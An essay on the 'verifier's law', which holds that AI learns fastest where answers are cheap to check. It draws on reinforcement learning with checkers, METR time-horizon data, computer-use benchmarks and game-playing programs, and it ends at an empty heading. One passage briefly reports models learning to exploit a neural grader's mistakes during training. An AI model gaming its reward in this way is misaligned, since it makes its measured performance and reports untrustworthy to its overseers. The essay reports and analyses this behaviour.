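# Does AI Advance Fastest Where Answers Are Cheap to Check?

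## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The verifier's law is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) learns tasks most readily when proposed answers are easy to judge. Jason Wei, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Meta, proposed it in the blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which the newsletter TLDR AI (2025) listed on 16 July 2025. The asymmetry is the difference in effort between finding an answer and checking one. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. The asymmetry can also run the other way, since anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general takes years.

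### Wei's law and its five properties

The "ease of training AI to solve a task", in Wei's wording, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". "Proportional" is loose here, because Wei offers no unit for either quantity. The law can rank tasks at best. What Wei does offer is a list of five properties that make a task verifiable:

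1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is. They agree about a completed Sudoku grid, and they don't about a poem.
2. Fast checking: a verdict takes a few seconds, as when a computer runs a short program against its tests.
3. Scalable checking: many verdicts can come at once. A thousand computers can mark a thousand algebra answers together, while a wine taster has to take the glasses in turn.
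4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution. Comparing a number with the correct number does this fairly well. A thin set of software tests does it badly, since faulty programs pass.
5. Continuous reward: the check ranks solutions by how good they are. Wei's example is to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, a problem of the kind that Google's AlphaEvolve search system works on. The size of the outer hexagon ranks any two packings.

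Wei concedes that most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) lack the fifth property because they mark each answer right or wrong, and suggests averaging the marks over many problems. But that average only ranks whole systems. Unlike partial credit, it doesn't show which of a system's failed attempts at a single problem came closest.

People can often make a task more verifiable by doing some work in advance. Few people can tell at a glance whether an answer to a competition mathematics problem is right, but anyone with the answer key can. Reading someone else's program to check that it works is tedious, but running a good set of test cases is quick. A verifier is any procedure for judging a proposed answer, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a human grader. Answer keys and tests lower the verification cost, which is the time, money and expertise needed to judge one more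 answer, though they may have taken a lot of work to prepare.

An answer key is a set of stored labels, or known correct answers. Obtaining them may take years of laboratory work, but they can then be used to check any number of attempts. Counting an answer key as an easy way to check answers makes the law broader than it first looks, but also vaguer. A large answer key is both a verifier and a data set, so a success built on one equally supports Wei's law and the view that data drives progress.

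When there is no answer key, a language model can check the answers instead. This takes little effort but is error-prone, more so in some subjects than others. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and estimated how much accuracy rises when a system keeps only the answers that a model accepts. Mathematical and logical tasks gained most, so using a model as a grader tends to help most on tasks that already had good checks.

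### Sutton's forerunner and Karpathy's version

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward, made a similar claim in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He wrote that an AI system can create and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it ...". Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could check a move by searching through the positions that followed from it, but it scored those positions with a human-tuned formula. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, could also assess and improve its scoring formula, which Sutton counted as a major strength.

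Sutton's condition is stricter than Wei's because the system itself has to do the verifying. He was worried about maintenance, since a system whose errors people must find can grow no larger than people can monitor. A human-written answer key meets this condition only partly. In a companion note from the day before, Sutton (2001) also observed that knowledge can be short to state and complex to verify. It is easy to say that there is a book on the table, but hard to spell out even some of the sights and touches that would confirm it. The essay adds that judging an outcome is a separate problem from knowing which outcome an action will produce, which matters for testing the law. A chess programmer can write down what every legal move does to the board, but nobody can do the same for carrying a bagel to a colleague's office, because the colleague may be out.

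Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a modern version of the claim in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 16 November 2025. He called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what neural networks can learn to do well, and named three conditions that allow a network to practice a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, efficient, so that many attempts are practical, and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Only the last condition concerns checking. A camera can be used to check immediately whether a robot has put a cup on a shelf, but somebody still has to put the cup back, and each attempt takes time. Wei's list includes how quickly an answer can be checked, but not how long each attempt takes.

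### How a model learns from a check

Language models usually start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict large amounts of existing text. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards comes later and uses a program to check the model's answers and compute the training signal. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described it as the major new training stage of 2025.

*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025), describes a detailed example. The researchers gave a pretrained model questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 separate attempts at each one. A program marked each attempt by comparing the final answer with a stored one or running the code against test cases, and it gave further marks for using the required format. The training procedure then compared the attempts by subtracting the group's average from each mark and dividing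 the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the marks differ.

In a smaller case, suppose two attempts out of eight are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, and each right attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to new questions. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

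The low-noise property mattered in the choice of grader. The researchers chose not to grade these questions with a neural network because they had seen models learn to exploit such a grader's mistakes during long training.

All of this depends on the attempts in a group getting different marks. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the average, every value is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The same happens if all eight are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the formula. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. All eight succeed with probability *p*⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is

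1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Success rate *p* | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Attempts needed, on average, per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | about 1 million |

At low success rates, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains a right answer is close to 8*p*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. A task that the model solves a thousand times less often therefore needs about a thousand times as many attempts, which take compute even if checking them takes none. A rare success is still useful for training. Bay and Yearick show that the strength of the update is proportional to √(*k*(8 − *k*))/8, where *k* is the number of right answers in the group. This gives 0.33 for a single success, about two-thirds of the 0.5 for an even split.

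The essay *bits per sample* makes the same point in terms of information. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a learner that sees the correct answer gains −log *p* bits, or about ten. A learner that is told only "right" or "wrong" gains at most about 0.011 bits per attempt on average, because the verdict is almost always "wrong". *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds a caution. Its author at first accepted this kind of reasoning, but then found the continued success of training on such verdicts "pretty mysterious". Bit counts measure how much feedback a learner receives, but probably reveal little about how useful each bit is.

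Wasted groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick calculated that, across 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would give the model nothing to learn from. In one data set described in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), the model never solved 57.5% of the problems and always solved 22.5%, which left 20% to learn from. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that 45.8% of groups were mixed when they trained a small model on mathematics in the ordinary way. They then kept the same checker but favoured problems that a short trial run had moved from unsolved to sometimes solved. This raised the share of mixed groups to 60.7%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The gain is modest, but it didn't come from a change in checking.

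Learning stops when a task is so hard that the model never gets it right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that earned no reward for 156 steps for this reason. The same set-up began to improve once its builders started it on an easier task. In *Wan-R1* (2026), researchers trained a video model on mazes, where a program can check a path exactly. Training on the reward alone gave poor results because the original model almost never produced a correct path, so the researchers first had to train it on worked examples.

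Wei acknowledges this problem in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, writing that imitating other people's solutions is useful for getting the success rate above zero. Hints are another remedy, though *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the question of whether a model that learns with hints does any better without them. Partial credit helps more directly. If the check can rank eight failed attempts, they receive different marks, and the model can learn from them even though none solved the problem. The fifth property, which most benchmarks lack, therefore matters most on the hardest tasks.

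### Four claims under one name

"Checkable tasks are easier for AI" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The claim can be about speed, meaning that AI improves faster where answers are easy to check. Karpathy seems to hold roughly this view. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. The claim can also be about level. Wei, for example, expects AI to be "much smarter at verifiable tasks". Speed and level can easily differ, because a skill can improve fast from a very low start and still be poor, and a skill that pretraining has already made good has little room left to improve.

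A stronger claim is that AI cannot get far on any task without cheap checking. Sutton's principle comes close to this. Great progress on a task where every judgement stayed slow and expensive would be evidence against the claim. Transfer complicates the test, since training on one task can improve performance on another. If practice at checkable mathematics made a model better at legal argument, that progress would not have required cheap checking of legal arguments, but it might still have required cheap checking of some other task.

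The last claim is that easy checking is enough for AI to succeed at a task. The mazes and the 156 idle steps refute this claim if it is taken literally. They don't refute Wei, who promises success only on tasks that are possible to solve, and in both cases the model began to make progress after a gentler start.

That clause still makes the rule hard to test, because whenever a checkable task stays unsolved, a defender can reply that it must not have been possible, or not yet. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei also writes that the rule makes no claim about how long AI would take to solve a problem. Factoring very large numbers, where a single multiplication checks the answer, could then stay out of reach for a century without contradicting the rule. To be testable, the rule needs a deadline or some independent evidence that a task is possible. Wei gave a deadline in the original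 post, predicting that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years". Evidence that a task is possible is easy to find when people already do it well, so such tasks are a fairer test than open problems.

### Rival explanations

Wei has also named other causes. *AI in 2025*, a summary of Wei's ideas, lists three predictors of where AI will advance soonest: whether the task is digital, whether people find it easy, and how much data exists for it. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* puts verifiability first in a list that also includes whether the relevant context fits into text, whether an adversary is trying to make the system fail, and whether the work is physical. Three rival explanations could best account for the same successes as the verifier's law.

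Training data is the most obvious alternative explanation. Models may do well at programming mainly because people have published so much code, and less because code can be tested. Dubach reports an example from Karpathy, who attributes the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the data the company used in training. The rules of chess were the same for both models, so games were equally easy to check.

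A simulator is a program that models the consequences of actions, so that a system can practise outside the real world. It provides what Sutton's bagel-carrier lacked and meets two of Karpathy's three conditions. If AI progress depends mainly on simulators, AI should improve more slowly at tasks that require slow, physical attempts than at tasks that run entirely in software, even when the results of the physical attempts can be checked instantly.

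The verifier's law could also result from researcher attention, meaning the people, money and computing power that a field devotes to a task. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that what is hard for people seems easy for machines, and vice versa, because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Similarly, researchers like tasks with clear scores and work on them, and AI improves at those tasks. Wei's argument that AI has solved most easily checked benchmarks is therefore consistent with either the verifier's law or this selection of tasks. However, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* also suggests that a lack of verifiers may be holding back legal reasoning.

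The rivals part company with the law in particular kinds of comparison:

| If the main cause is… | Of two tasks with equally cheap checks… | A task with costly checks… |
|---|---|---|
| cheap checking | both should advance at a similar pace | should lag |
| data | the one with more examples should lead | can advance if people have left plenty to imitate |
| a fast simulator | the one that software can imitate should lead | can advance if the simulator is accurate |
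| researcher attention | the more popular one should lead | can advance if someone pays for the judging |

Most of the record can't be used to fill in this table, because the possible causes usually occur together. Chess has exact rules, is very easy to simulate, comes with a huge archive of games and has attracted programmers for decades. Business strategy has none of the first three, so any of the four explanations could account for the difference in AI progress between the two. Randomly assigning verifiers to professions isn't feasible either. That leaves natural experiments, meaning comparisons in the record where one possible cause differs and the others stay nearly the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at chess come close, though GPT-4 was also a stronger model in general. Even in a clean case, the effect of attention would be hard to isolate, because attention mostly works by funding data, simulators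 and verifiers.

Testing the claim also requires deciding how checkable a task is before looking at how well AI does on it. This is difficult because a task may be labelled "hard to verify" because AI is bad at it, which makes the law true by definition. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested 12 models, released over about three years, on reproducing one published AI experiment, and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed on a pass-or-fail verdict, although the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker could hardly have told them apart, so in 2023 the task would have looked unverifiable. This is a single task with three attempts per model, but the problem is general.

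## Measured rates of progress in different domains

To compare progress in domains as different as mathematics and driving, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A system's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The system usually works several times faster than people on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The first measurements covered software and research tasks, where horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, extended the method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driving software.

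### How METR estimated the horizons

The study relied almost entirely on published scores. METR fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time people need for the task, *h* is the system's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so a system with a one-hour horizon has a 35% chance on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers added an allowance for lucky guesses.

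For benchmarks with separate scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard groups, METR found the *h* and β that best fitted the scores. When only an overall percentage was available, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the *h* that would produce that percentage. On METR's own suite, estimates from this shortcut were within a factor of two of those from the full method, and usually within 25%.

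The human times varied widely in quality. For most of METR's own 170 tasks, they came from timed human completions, but about 24 tasks had only estimates. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond included two experts' time ratings for each question. For OSWorld and WebArena, which test whether AI can operate a computer, METR used the length of human demonstrations and recorded sessions. The times for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, were estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need. For competition mathematics and programming, METR relied heavily on one researcher, Thomas Kwa, who timed himself on 28 problems from the MATH benchmark and estimated from memory of interview practice that easy, medium and hard programming puzzles took about 8, 20 and 40 minutes.

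METR measured driving differently, using the average distance Tesla's software drives between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over. The distances came from a website that combines data from surveys and tracking apps, and METR converted them to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. The figures may overstate the software's ability, since drivers may use it only where they expect it to work well.

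In mathematics, science questions and software, the best systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months. Horizons are a poor measure of video understanding, because a question about a long film may take no more steps than one about a short clip. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so extrapolation would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes of video.

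### A lower level and a slower rate

METR put the computer-use gap at about 50-fold as of March 2025, or about two years. A horizon has to double about 5.6 times (log₂ 50) to grow 50-fold, which takes about 23 months if it doubles every four months. At that rate, a 40-fold gap is a lag of 21 months and a 100-fold gap is a lag of 27. The assumed doubling time matters more than the exact gap. A 50-fold gap is a lag of 11 months if the horizon doubles every two months, and nearly three years if it doubles every six.

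The table uses the doubling times METR found to compare a reference domain that starts at 100 minutes with one that starts lower and one that grows more slowly.

| Months elapsed | Reference: doubles every 4 months | 50 times lower, doubles every 4 months | Same start, doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 min | 2 min | 100 min |
| 12 | 800 min | 16 min | 152 min |
| 24 | 6,400 min | 128 min | 230 min |
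| 36 | 51,200 min | 1,024 min | 348 min |

As long as the rates hold, the low starter stays 50 times behind the reference, or about two years. It overtakes the slow grower after 28 months. Ranking those two by their starting levels would have put them in the wrong order for most purposes. This is a reason to be wary of any argument about the verifier's law that relies on how good AI is at something today.

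Rates are also easier to measure than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software data, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, a shift of that size corresponds to about five months of lag.

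The size of the gap may mislead for another reason. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use behaves similarly, much of the distance between 2 and 100 minutes is easy to cover. But the two-year lag doesn't depend heavily on this. Nguyen and Fithian put the software horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes, so computer use in March 2025 was roughly where software had been two years before.

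### Scoring the domains on verification cost

How each domain judges an attempt can be written down without looking at how well AI does.

| Domain | Who or what judges an attempt | Cost of one more verdict | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | a program with an answer key | negligible | 50–200 minutes | about 3 months on one contest set |
| Science questions | a program with an experts' answer key | negligible | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
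| Software | a program that runs tests | low | 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use | a program that inspects the computer afterwards | low | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla driving | a driver who takes over | high, since someone has to ride along | not comparable | about 20 months |

Driving fits the law, but physical attempts are also slow, so a rival explanation could also account for the result. Computer use fits less well. OSWorld has 369 tasks, such as editing a document or changing a setting. Steel.dev, which tracks results, describes its checker as code that examines the final state of the machine, so nobody has to read the output. If easy checking were enough to determine the level of ability, computer use should have been close to programming.

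One defence of the hypothesis is that OSWorld's checks were worse than they looked. When XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, overhauled the benchmark in July 2025, it addressed more than 300 problems, including websites that had changed, ambiguous instructions and fragile checks. It also moved the tests to cloud machines that could run 50 times as many in parallel, cutting a full evaluation to under an hour. So OSWorld in early 2025 did poorly on two of Wei's five properties, low noise and scalability. This probably slowed some work, but it can't be the main explanation. METR reports that in the original OSWorld tests, more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures involved clicks in the wrong place, often when the agent had a good plan.

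Misplaced clicks don't fully explain the low scores either, because WebArena agents could read the page's underlying structure and still lagged. The early data do fit the narrower claim about speed. Computer use was easy to check, and although it started from a low level, it improved about as fast as other easily checked domains. The low starting point needs another explanation, possibly that pretraining text teaches a model little about finding things on a screen.

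Even the support for the speed claim is weak, because almost all the tasks in the study were easy to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are "nearly always cheap to run and score", and so easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Everything in the table except driving is a benchmark. Similar growth rates among tasks that are easy to check can't be used to predict how fast a task that is hard to check would improve. METR also thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for areas where progress is likely within months, which would leave out stagnant areas. Its sample had nothing on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

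METR acknowledges in a later note that both problems affect its own software suite. The suite's developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one to two years. Any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so to avoid overstating real ability, a test has to be more realistic than the exercises AI companies build for themselves, which is hard to achieve.

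The overstatement may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are shaky because they compare projections with company data. Taken at face value, they make the gap between benchmark tasks and real work inside those two companies nearly as wide as the 2025 gap between software and computer use.

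### Whether the computer-use lag closed

AI agents have improved rapidly on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The best early model completed 12.24% of its tasks, while people completed 72.36%, according to Steel.dev. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%. But a typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and the software tasks that AI could complete had become much longer over the same period.

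*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the short tasks with 108 long ones, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts while new emails change the requirements. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as before. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the old tasks, completed 20.6% of the new ones. It scored 54.8% with partial credit, which was based on an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs still did nearly all the checking, and AI judges decided only 11.5% of the score. Ability at computer use was still well behind, even though partial credit was easier to check than on most benchmarks.

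A rough version of METR's shortcut, with every task set to the median length and β set to 0.6, converts these scores into time horizons. Opus 4.8's estimated horizon is about 13 minutes on the old benchmark and 20 minutes on the new one, which is decent agreement. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists two runs of Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Opus 5, at the same effort setting. They completed 44.33% and 31.43% of tasks, which correspond to horizons of about 74 and 39 minutes.

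Software horizons also grew. On METR's measure, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite was running out of hard tasks. METR added longer tasks in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on the expanded suite, the best models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

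Forty hours is about 32 times the higher Opus 5 estimate and 61 times the lower one. At 3.6 months per doubling, computer use was then 18 to 21 months behind software, compared with about 23 months in early 2025. The lag may have shrunk a little, but the estimate is too crude to be sure. Steel.dev warns that OSWorld 2.0 results mix versions with different tasks and grading, and the newest models have no fully comparable score. The time a task takes people is also a poorer guide to its difficulty in computer use than in software. *OSWorld 2.0* found that only 11.1% of the tasks that take people under half an hour were easy for agents, and concluded that horizon trends from software carry over only partly.

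Working through a screen has become much less of an obstacle for AI agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) compares models on the same 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, done once from screenshots with clicks and keystrokes and once by running code. A program marked the saved files both times. The best models scored 98% through the screen and two to three points more with code, but using the screen cost two to three times as much. Several models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. On the longer OSWorld 2.0 tasks, agents fail mostly because they lose track of requirements and don't check their own work.

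The 2025 study lacked a comparison with tasks that take a lot of effort to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on METR's November update, which included some. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The verifier's law predicts this pattern, but the results measure performance at only one date, so they don't show whether useful designs are six months or ten years away.

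## Board games and video games

Games, where the rules determine who won, are the oldest test of AI on tasks with easily checked answers. Games also have fast simulators, so progress in them could be due to the clear results or to how easily programs can practise. The two are hard to separate, since a program that can simulate a game of chess needs only a few more lines of code to recognise checkmate.

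### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Its method was self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that starts with random settings and improves through a repeated cycle:

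1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability *p* for each move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search simulates 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has tried less often. The share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new probability, π, which is usually better than *p*, and the program picks its move accordingly.
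3. When the game ends, the rules give the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program attaches this result to every position in the game, from the viewpoint of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty that keeps the network's settings from growing too large.

Suppose the network forecast +0.2 for a position, and the player then lost. A loss counts as −1, so the squared error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the forecast. If the search raised a move's probability from 10% to 40%, training also pushes the network's own probability towards 40%, so the next search starts from better suggestions. One result is weak evidence about a position, since players can make good moves in games they lose, but over millions of games the errors mostly cancel out.

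| Game | Training games | Hours taken | Time at one minute a game, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 | 84 years |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 | 46 years |
| Go | 21 million | 34 | 40 years |

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play 44 million chess games in nine hours, so each chip finished a game about every 3.7 seconds. Playing that many games on physical boards in the same time would require about 81,000 boards in use at once, even if each game lasted only a minute. At the reported 40 milliseconds a move, DeepMind's games averaged roughly 90 moves. The program ran 800 simulations per move, or about 70,000 for each final result it received.

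Self-play also avoids the wasted attempts that are common when a system trains on fixed problems. A player facing a copy of itself wins about half of the games that aren't drawn, however weak it is, so the results stay informative from the first random moves to superhuman play.

### Why Go took so long

Computers could simulate Go perfectly and determine who had won long before any program played it well. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Go programs stayed far below professionals for almost two more decades because unfinished games were hard to judge. Counting the pieces in chess gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all alike, and whether a group of them is strong may depend on what happens fifty moves later.

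A Go program could therefore check a finished game with very little computation, but it had no quick way to check a single move. Go lacked the last of Wei's five properties, a reward that ranks imperfect attempts. Chess programmers had written a substitute by hand.

A game's result comes only at the end, so it doesn't directly show which earlier moves were good. DeepMind's AlphaGo solved this problem in 2016 with neural networks that learned to judge moves and positions, first from records of human games and then from self-play. AlphaZero's *v*, a forecast of the result from the current position, serves the same purpose but was learned without human records. Both programs learned from the results of finished games how to evaluate positions in the middle of a game.

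TD-Gammon had already learned backgammon from results in the 1990s, and Silver and colleagues list several attempts to do the same in chess. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Meep, from 2009, learned by self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, and Giraffe reached a similar standard in 2015. Programs with learned neural networks still couldn't compete with the best hand-tuned ones. By 2017 DeepMind had deeper networks, a search method that tolerated their errors and thousands of specialised chips. It is unclear how much each contributed, but the result of a chess game had been just as easy to check in 1995.

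### Clear results under other conditions

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, showed that planning doesn't require a perfect simulator, at least in Go, chess and shogi. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in the search with a model that MuZero learned for each game. The model only had to predict rewards, good moves and the likely result, and didn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games.

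But MuZero practised in the real game. Its main run on the Atari video games used 20 billion frames per game. Training took 12 hours, but playing that many frames at the console's 60 frames a second would take about ten and a half years. A version trained on less data used 200 million frames, which a single real console could supply in about 39 days. Its median score was still 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the main version. For simple games, a very fast simulator may therefore be more a convenience than a requirement.

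Hidden information makes a game's result a less reliable measure of how well someone played. A poker player can bet well and lose, and the right bet depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. The program Libratus still beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017, partly by making unusually large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The successful poker methods depended on the number of possible hands being small (1,326 in Texas hold'em).

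Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash learned it from scratch by self-play and reached expert level, as *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports, but the best human players remained stronger. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presented Ataraxos, which beat the most decorated Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Ataraxos trained on 163 million games in a week using 16 graphics processors, with about a thirtieth of DeepNash's games and a five-hundredth of its computing cost.

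This is a fairly clean natural experiment because the rules and the check were the same and both teams had a simulator. Ataraxos had a faster simulator, but that can't explain why it needed so many fewer games. Sokota and colleagues mainly credit a better way of controlling how much each training update changes the system's play. Their simulator was designed for about 10 million board updates a second. At that speed, all 208 billion steps of the training run would take under six hours, so most of the week must have been spent on the networks.

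The simulator had a second use in Stratego. Ataraxos includes a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and in self-play the program has a record of what those pieces are. It could therefore label every prediction automatically, which would not be possible with an archive of games between humans who kept their pieces hidden.

StarCraft, a video game in which players build economies and armies in real time, also has an unambiguous winner, but the final result alone gave AI systems too little guidance about where to begin. DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated human replays before turning to self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) that earlier systems for StarCraft and other games with enormous numbers of possible actions relied on human data or on hand-made rewards for intermediate steps.

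Some real-time strategy games may not require human examples. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a system for a simpler game of this kind, with only wins and losses as its reward. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Their simulator runs at over 40 million frames a second on one GPU, so even discoveries that are rare in any one game could turn up often during training.

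The sharpest contrast is Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe in which players need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It became superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full seven-player game its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. The follow-up *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA as playing poorly with anyone but itself.

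In a two-player game with opposed interests, a strategy that holds up against a perfect opponent holds up against everyone. With seven players, several sets of conventions can each be stable, much as driving on the left and driving on the right both work. Self-play settled on a different set from the one people use. The scoring was just as clear for the later system, but that system also used data about how people play. It avoided the mismatch by penalising moves that strayed too far from a model of human play.

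### The case for the score and the case for the simulator

A simulator without a score gives a system no goal. If AlphaZero had never received a result, it could have played 44 million legal games of chess and learned which positions follow from which, but it would have had no basis for preferring any of them. A score can also help a system build the simulator itself, which strengthens the argument. MuZero built its model of each game largely by learning to predict rewards and results.

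Having a score but no simulator allows too few attempts, as the 84 years of chess show. Diplomacy is probably the best evidence for this view, because self-play simulated the rules perfectly but simulated human players badly. Sokota and colleagues describe a similar limit on their own method, which they expect to help with strategic problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

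Both arguments fit a simple sum, in which the time needed for a judged attempt is the time to make the attempt plus the time to check it. In AlphaZero's chess, an attempt took nearly four seconds on one chip and the check took almost no time. A faster check would have made no difference, but playing on real boards with real clocks would have made the project hopeless. Where an attempt takes a second and an expert needs all day to judge it, the total depends almost entirely on the checking time.

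This also explains why the verifier's law helps little in ranking games. Checking took almost no effort in any of them, yet AI first beat the best players at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016, at two-player poker in 2017 and at Stratego in 2025. Simulators don't explain the order either, since programmers could have written one for any of these games decades ago. Researcher attention is a poor explanation for Stratego. According to Sokota and colleagues, earlier industrial work on the game took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computing. A team of six then succeeded for a few thousand dollars, though it could build on what others had learned. Most of the variation in timing seems to come from the structure of each game and the algorithms available at the time.

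### Rare wins and language models

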